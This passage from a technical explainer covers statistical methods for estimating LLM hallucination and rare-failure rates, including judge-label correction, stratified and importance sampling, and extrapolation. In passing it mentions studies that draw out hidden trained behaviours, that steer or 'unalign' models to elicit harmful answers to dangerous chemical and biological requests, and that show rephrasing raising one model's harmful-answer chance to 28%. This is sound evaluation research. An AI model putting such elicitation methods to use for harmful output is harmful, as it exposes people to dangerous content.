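The estimate ignores the judge when λ is 0 and is the same as plain PPI when λ is 1. The best λ is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels, multiplied by n/(n + m). For yes-or-no labels, the covariance divided by the variance is how much a flag raises the chance of a hallucination. In the example, this increase is 0.39, because 40% of flagged outputs and 0.6% of passed outputs are hallucinations. Plain PPI counts each flag as one full hallucination, and it improves on the human labels alone only if the increase is more than 0.5.

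In the calibration set above, the judge flagged 8.5% of the outputs, slightly more than the 8% in the large set. This suggests that the 200 outputs happened to include a few too many hallucinations, so the tuned method lowers the rate estimated from human labels from 4% to 4 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 3.8%. The typical margin is about 2.2 points, narrower than with the human labels alone.

The gain depends on the correlation, r, between the judge's labels and the human labels. With many judged outputs, m human labels become worth about

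m / (1 − r²)

labels. The correlation in the example is 0.56, so the 200 labels do the work of about 290. A correlation of 0.3 would add only 10%, while 0.9 would make each label worth about five.

The correlation depends on the hallucination rate as well as on the judge, so the judge helps least with models that rarely hallucinate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the correlation is 0.81 when 30% of outputs are hallucinations, which almost triples the value of each label. When 1% of outputs are hallucinations, the correlation is 0.34, which increases the value of each label by about 13%.

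*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds beyond the example. In large samples with randomly chosen calibration labels, plain PPI is at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen correction, and for yes-or-no labels no well-behaved method is more precise than tuned PPI. In the paper's simulations, tuned PPI intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When the simulated judge's sensitivity and specificity were both only 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI intervals.

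The results on real votes were less encouraging. Chen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per comparison) for calibration. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 27 to 30 with tuned PPI. A textbook interval from the calibration votes alone would be only about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges added no precision. In several comparisons, the judges were barely better than chance.

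PPI's usual intervals rely on the central limit theorem, so they aren't very reliable when the calibration set has only seven or eight hallucinations. Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that the predictor, here the judge, doesn't depend on the data used to check it, so an evaluator who rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the calibration labels needs new labels to measure the judge's errors.

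### A judge in a due-diligence system

Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, applied tuned PPI to hallucinations in a working product. The system answers an investment fund's questions about companies it may buy, by retrieving passages from their documents and citing them. It answered 121 questions 20 times each. A sentence counted as a hallucination if it contained anything that didn't follow from the cited sources. People labeled a sample of sentences, and GPT-4o labeled the full set:

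| Topic | Human labels | Judge labels | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Human labels' effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 140 | 3,985 | 79% | 67% | 156 |
| IT | 141 | 3,799 | 80% | 73% | 142 |
| Human resources | 139 | 2,408 | 88% | 82% | 162 |

Human labelers found hallucinations in 12 to 20% of sentences, depending on the topic, and the PPI estimates were very close to these rates. The last column shows how many human labels would have given the same precision without the judge. On IT, almost 4,000 judge labels improved precision less than one extra human label would have.

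For finance, the judge improves precision as much as 16 more human labels would. Martinon and colleagues used a hallucination rate of 20% in a simulation of this topic. At that rate, the judge reduces the margin of error from about 6.6 points to 6.3, giving an interval of about 14% to 26%. Reducing the margin to 4 points would have required a judge that agreed with people 93% of the time. Martinon and colleagues note that writing a prompt good enough for this can take longer than labeling more sentences.

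Even these margins are probably too small. The formula doesn't allow for the fact that sentences from repeated answers to the same question are related. Standard PPI also assumes a simple random sample, but this sample took three sentences from each cluster of similar sentences. If the clusters differed in size, sentences in small clusters were more likely to be selected.

Uncorrected judge labels can make results less reliable. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from social science and tested hypotheses about differences between groups. With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of tests showed an effect that didn't exist (a false positive). Combining human labels with uncorrected model labels raised this to 30 to 40%. Correction methods brought false positives down to the intended level but made the tests miss many more real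 effects. These results are for regressions; when evaluators estimate a single rate, tuning limits the loss of precision.

### Choosing outputs by the judge's verdict

A random sample of 200 outputs contains only about 16 that the judge flagged, although flagged outputs are the ones whose status is most uncertain. The evaluator can instead stratify the sample by the judge's verdict, label equal numbers of flagged and passed outputs, and weight each group's hallucination rate by its share of all outputs. With 100 labels from each group, the estimate in the example is 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 0.6%, which is again about 3.75%. The margin is about 1.6 points, smaller than that of tuned PPI with a random sample of 200. However, this margin is less reliable than it looks, because there is a more than 50% chance that people will find no hallucinations among the 100 passed outputs. The estimated standard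 error would then leave out the judge's misses, although by the rule of three, these could add as much as 2.8 points to the overall rate.

Specificity needs the same weights. About 60 of the 100 flagged outputs would be sound, so calculating specificity from the 200 labels without weights would give 62% instead of 95%.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* corrects a judge in this way. The study compares two methods for making a model describe a behavior it learned in training. A hallucination is a description of a distinctive behavior the model doesn't have. By the judge's labels, the older method produced hallucinations in 59% of responses and the new one in 29%. Six raters, four people and two AI models, checked a sample from each of the judge's categories. Weighting each category by its share of the full data gave corrected rates of 59% and 35%. Using only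 the three volunteers' labels, the rates were 51% and 40%, so the new method still appeared better, but by much less.

The correction did not cover the first judge, which separated correct descriptions from the rest, so the corrected hallucination rates may still reflect any errors it made.

Such corrections can be unstable when small groups have large weights. For one trained behavior, the first judge counted 3% of the new method's descriptions as correct, but the corrected figure was 40%. Nearly all of that increase came from about seven responses the judge had rejected, each weighted at about 14% of the total.

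### When the calibration labels come from elsewhere

All the margins so far assume that the calibration outputs come from the same source as the rest, but evaluators often want to reuse old labels. Lee and colleagues argue for the Rogan-Gladen correction here, because a judge's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when the hallucination rate changes. They simulated test outputs with a true accuracy of 50% and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased throughout.

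The same thing happens in the example if the calibration labels come from harder questions, on which 20% of outputs were hallucinations. The judge would flag 21% of those outputs, and the true rate in the new outputs is still 3.75%:

| Method | Margin with 200 labels from the same source | Estimate with labels from the harder questions | What must be the same in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.6 points | 20% | The hallucination rate |
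| Rogan-Gladen | 4.0 points | 3.75% | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Plain PPI | 3.2 points | 7% | The judge's rate minus the human rate |
| Tuned PPI | 2.2 points | About 10% | The human rate minus λ times the judge's rate |
| Labels chosen by verdict | 1.6 points | About 10% | The chance of a hallucination among flagged outputs and among passed ones |

Both papers are right about the conditions they studied. Fresh random labels automatically satisfy every assumption in the last column, so there is no good reason to accept the wider Rogan-Gladen interval. With old labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction is the only one of the five that can still be valid after the hallucination rate changes.

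The corrected estimate is reliable only if the judge's error rates stay the same on the new outputs, and harder questions may well confuse the judge too. With a raw rate of 8%, the true rate is 1.3% if the specificity on the new outputs is 93% instead of 95%, and 6.1% if it is 97%. Ravikumar found that one judge mislabeled 2% of the checked titles in a film catalog, 8% in a catalog of local businesses and 22% in a toy catalog, so error rates from one subject can be badly wrong for another.

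Comparisons between models are even easier to distort. Suppose two models both hallucinate 3.75% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 95% for the first and 92% for the second, perhaps because the second writes longer answers. If the evaluator uses the first model's calibration set for both, the second model's corrected rate is 7.4%, so it appears to hallucinate about twice as often as the first.

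Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which sharing a calibration set between two models ranked them in the wrong order. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and one shared calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points below Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49 points below). The uncorrected estimate also wrongly favored Qwen, but by about 13 points, which was much closer to the truth.

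Youden's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Because the correction divides by J, a low value greatly magnifies any error in the assumed error rates. Separate calibration sets removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points worse to 53 points better. Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model did best. It correctly put Gemma ahead, by 15 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 points still excluded the true difference.

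Tuned PPI is safer with a weak judge because λ shrinks towards zero as J does, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. But shared labels are still a problem. Fiedler shows that tuned PPI is unbiased with another model's calibration set only if λ is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction. For the harder questions above, this gives 20% + 1.25 × (8% − 21%), or 3.75%.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between models, all with intervals. A difference clearly different from zero is a reason not to share calibration labels between models, but a difference near zero doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction produced a gap of 9 points between two models that were almost equally accurate. Checking the difference also requires human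 labels for every model, which offsets some of the labelling work that sharing saves.

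## Estimating rates too low for an ordinary sample

When hallucinations are very rare, a random sample consists almost entirely of sound outputs. For a rate p close to zero, the standard error is about √(p/n), so a standard error of ε takes about

n ≈ p / ε²

outputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, give the example of a model that fails once in 100,000 times. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 1 in a million takes 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁶)², or 10 million outputs, which would contain about 100 failures. About 300,000 outputs without a failure would show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, but not how far below.

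Evaluators can find failures faster by testing more of the cases where they expect them, then correcting for having done so.

### Sampling risky requests more heavily

Suppose 5% of the requests a model receives ask for citations, and it hallucinates on 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. With a simple random sample of 1,000 labeled responses, the margin of error is 0.48 percentage points, almost as large as the rate.

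The evaluator can instead stratify the sample by type of request and weight each group's rate by its share of traffic, W. The margin is smallest when each group's number of labels is proportional to

W_h √( p_h(1 − p_h) )

This rule is known as Neyman allocation. It gives 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 for citation requests and 0.95 × 0.032 = 0.030 for the rest, so a third of the labels should go to citation requests:

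| Citation requests + other requests | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 + 950 (same shares as the traffic) | 0.46 points |
| 333 + 667 (optimal) | 0.28 points |
| 500 + 500 | 0.29 points |
| 900 + 100 | 0.60 points |

A simple random sample would need about 2,900 labels to match the optimal split. Putting 900 labels on citation requests is worse than sampling at random, because it leaves too few for the other 95% of traffic.

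As with labels chosen by a judge's verdict, the calculated margin can be too small. There is a 51% chance that the 667 other requests produce no hallucinations, in which case the margin would shrink to about 0.16 points. By the rule of three, those requests could still add as much as 0.43 points to the overall rate, so the evaluator should report that limit as well.

### When the groups are badly chosen

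If citation requests and the others both had a rate of 0.6%, the split of 333 and 667 would give a margin of 0.56 points. The estimate would still be right on average, but less precise than one from a simple random sample. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains that stratifying reduces the variance when items within each group are alike and the groups have different averages.

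A wrong traffic share does more harm. If citation requests make up 8% of traffic but the evaluator assumes 5%, the estimate will center on 0.6% when the true rate is 0.9%, and labeling more responses won't correct the error.

The optimal split also depends on the groups' rates, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. *ReLE* (2026), which describes a system for testing Chinese language models, uses a pilot on 5% of each group's items, then assigns more tests to the groups whose results vary most. This is risky when hallucinations are rare. In a group with a rate of 0.1%, a pilot of 50 outputs has a 95% chance of finding no hallucinations, which would make the group appear to need no further tests. Evaluators should therefore assume a rate above zero for every group when planning the split.

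### Importance sampling

Instead of dividing items into a few groups, an evaluator can give each item its own chance of selection. If P is the probability of an item in normal use and Q is its probability in the test, then each failure counts as P/Q of a failure:

estimate = (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) P(zᵢ) / Q(zᵢ)

Here f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If an item is 20 times as likely to appear in the test as in normal use, a failure on it counts as one twentieth of a failure. This method is called importance sampling, and its estimate is right on average as long as every item that could fail has some chance of being drawn under Q.

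Pinterest uses a method of this kind to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how items are selected in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score from another model. In a simulation, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Making the score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but caused almost no bias.

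Relying too heavily on the score was worse than not using it. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, the intervals became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score and about 1.6 times as wide as with no score. A few low-scoring violations then had very large weights, so the estimate depended on whether the sample included one.

### Learning where a model fails

Kim and colleagues had no risk score, so they used the cross-entropy method to learn Q from the model's failures. They took nine templates for arithmetic word problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 problems from each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times, and the problem counted as a failure if the most common answer was wrong or there was a tie.

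The failures were highly concentrated on particular values in the problems. One template asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has, and 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on it occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, the model gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the number for cups of water in the ratio was 1. The model often converted the cup into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. For Gemini, a single value accounted for 81% of failures on a template about harvesting fruit.

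The method has six steps:

1. Start with a Q that makes every value of every parameter equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, have the model answer them, and keep the failures.
3. For each parameter, calculate the share of failures with each value, weighting every failure by P/Q.
4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
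6. Mix Q with the original distribution, so that every problem keeps some chance of selection, and estimate the failure rate from a sample drawn from the mixture.

In the sugar template, the number of cups of water runs from 1 to 15, so Q at first picks 1 about 7% of the time. If 86% of the failures in every round have the value 1, Q picks it about 58% of the time after ten rounds. If a tenth of the final sample is drawn from the original distribution, 53% of the sample has the value 1. Each failure with that value then counts as one eighth of a failure, considering only this parameter.

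Drawing part of the sample from the original distribution limits the damage if Q is wrong. If a tenth of the sample comes from the original distribution, every problem is at least a tenth as likely to be drawn as in normal use, so no failure can count as more than ten failures.

### Savings and estimated rates

For Gemini on the fruit template, the cross-entropy method needed 156 times fewer problems than random sampling to get an equally narrow interval, by far the largest reduction. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with enough failures to study, the median reduction was about 4.6-fold when the models had the most votes per problem and a tenth of the sample came from the original distribution. One combination showed no reduction.

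The saving depends heavily on voting. With four votes per problem instead of 16, Gemini's saving on the fruit template was almost nothing (1.06 times). Voting removes a model's occasional errors and leaves its consistent ones, which are the ones Q can learn. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for single answers, which most users get.

The savings are also somewhat optimistic for new tests. Kim and colleagues tried several batch and sample sizes, kept only the results whose 99% intervals had coverage between 98% and 100%, and calculated savings from the best of those. They could check coverage because they had stored many answers to every problem. An evaluator with a new task would have to choose the batch and sample sizes without that check.

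The estimates can separate models that an ordinary test couldn't. On a template about fish, with 16 votes per problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of problems and Qwen on 0.0614%. Both are more than 99.9% accurate, and each would most likely make no errors in a random test of 1,000 problems. Telling these rates apart with 80% power would take about 52,000 random problems per model. With importance sampling, the 99% intervals extend about 0.002 percentage points either way.

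But on another template, with the same number of votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.16% of problems while Qwen had no failures, so gpt-oss-20b isn't more reliable on every template.

### Why open-ended answers are harder

The arithmetic problems have two convenient features that most factual questions lack. Each problem combines a few listed values, so Q needs only a probability for each value, and a program can check every answer. A question about a historical figure has no such list, and a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether the answer is true.

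When hallucinations are rare, most of the items a judge flags may not contain one. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items are violations and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the same judge would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 automated judges at the education company MagicSchool, reports that a false alarm rate of just 1% overwhelmed the people reviewing the flags.

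Correcting the rate statistically is impractical at this level, because measuring a false alarm rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 1 in a million would take about a billion human labels. Having people check every output the judge flags would take far fewer labels, about 10,000 for 10 million outputs, but it wouldn't reveal the hallucinations the judge missed. Importance sampling doesn't remove the need for human checks, because without them it estimates how often the judge would flag outputs in normal use, including false alarms.

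Another approach is to keep the question fixed and make the model more likely to fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this by adjusting a model's internal activations to encourage the unwanted behavior. Each output is then weighted by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. On harmful requests, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The researchers also tested it on hallucinations, using 20 leading questions and two small models. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, but it helped less than for sycophancy, which was rarer.

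The method requires access to the model's weights, and each estimate applies to one wording of one question. Rephrasing a harmful request raised one model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Estimating an overall hallucination rate would still require a representative sample of questions.

Long answers make the weights unstable. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time. If the original model were 5% more likely than the altered model to choose each of 200 tokens, the answer's weight would be about 17,000. They reduce this problem by training the altered model to produce the rare event while staying close to the original. For some events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their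 method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The tests used small models and events simple enough to verify, such as whether certain tokens appeared.

The altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. If it almost never makes a mistake that the original makes, most samples will miss that mistake and the estimate will be too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a similar problem with searching for inputs that trigger a rare output. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds none, so the estimated rate is zero. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead, and repeatedly shifts effort towards partly written answers that look likely to end in failure.

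### Extrapolating from more common failures

Some methods measure failures where they are common and extend the trend to where they are rare. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model from before and after training that makes a failure rarer. They reverse the effect of that training, and continue past the earlier version, until the failure is common enough to measure with about 1,000 labels. They then use the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate is changing, and extend a straight line with that slope back to the trained model to estimate its failure rate.

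Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, some of which were as low as a few in 100,000. The main assumption is that the line stays straight. This evidently wasn't always true, since one estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high.

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same outputs. In one coding task, the failing programs that the trained model wrote never appeared in the amplified sample. The importance sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, and the upper end of its 95% interval was only 2% of the directly measured rate. The extrapolated estimate was 1.3 times the measured rate. All these tests used one small model, short pieces of code and automatic checks, so accuracy could be quite different for factual answers.

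In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across questions instead. They estimate the probability p that each question produces the unwanted behavior and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest-scoring questions, relating ψ to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.

Suppose one question in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 5.0%. The scores are about −1.5 and −1.1, so each tenfold increase in the number of questions adds 0.4. The forecast is then 13% for the worst question in 10,000 and 26% for the worst in 100,000.

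Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, measuring the probability that the model would give a specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the top ten.

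These forecasts concern the single worst question. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when a model answers many questions once each. Those forecasts, made from 1,000 questions, were typically off by a factor of about 20. Neither type of forecast estimates an average hallucination rate.

The method assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions and that the trend among the top ten continues. Evaluators can partly check the second assumption on their own data by using a random 100 of 1,000 questions to forecast the worst of the 1,000. A good result would support a forecast for 10,000 questions more strongly than one for 10 million.
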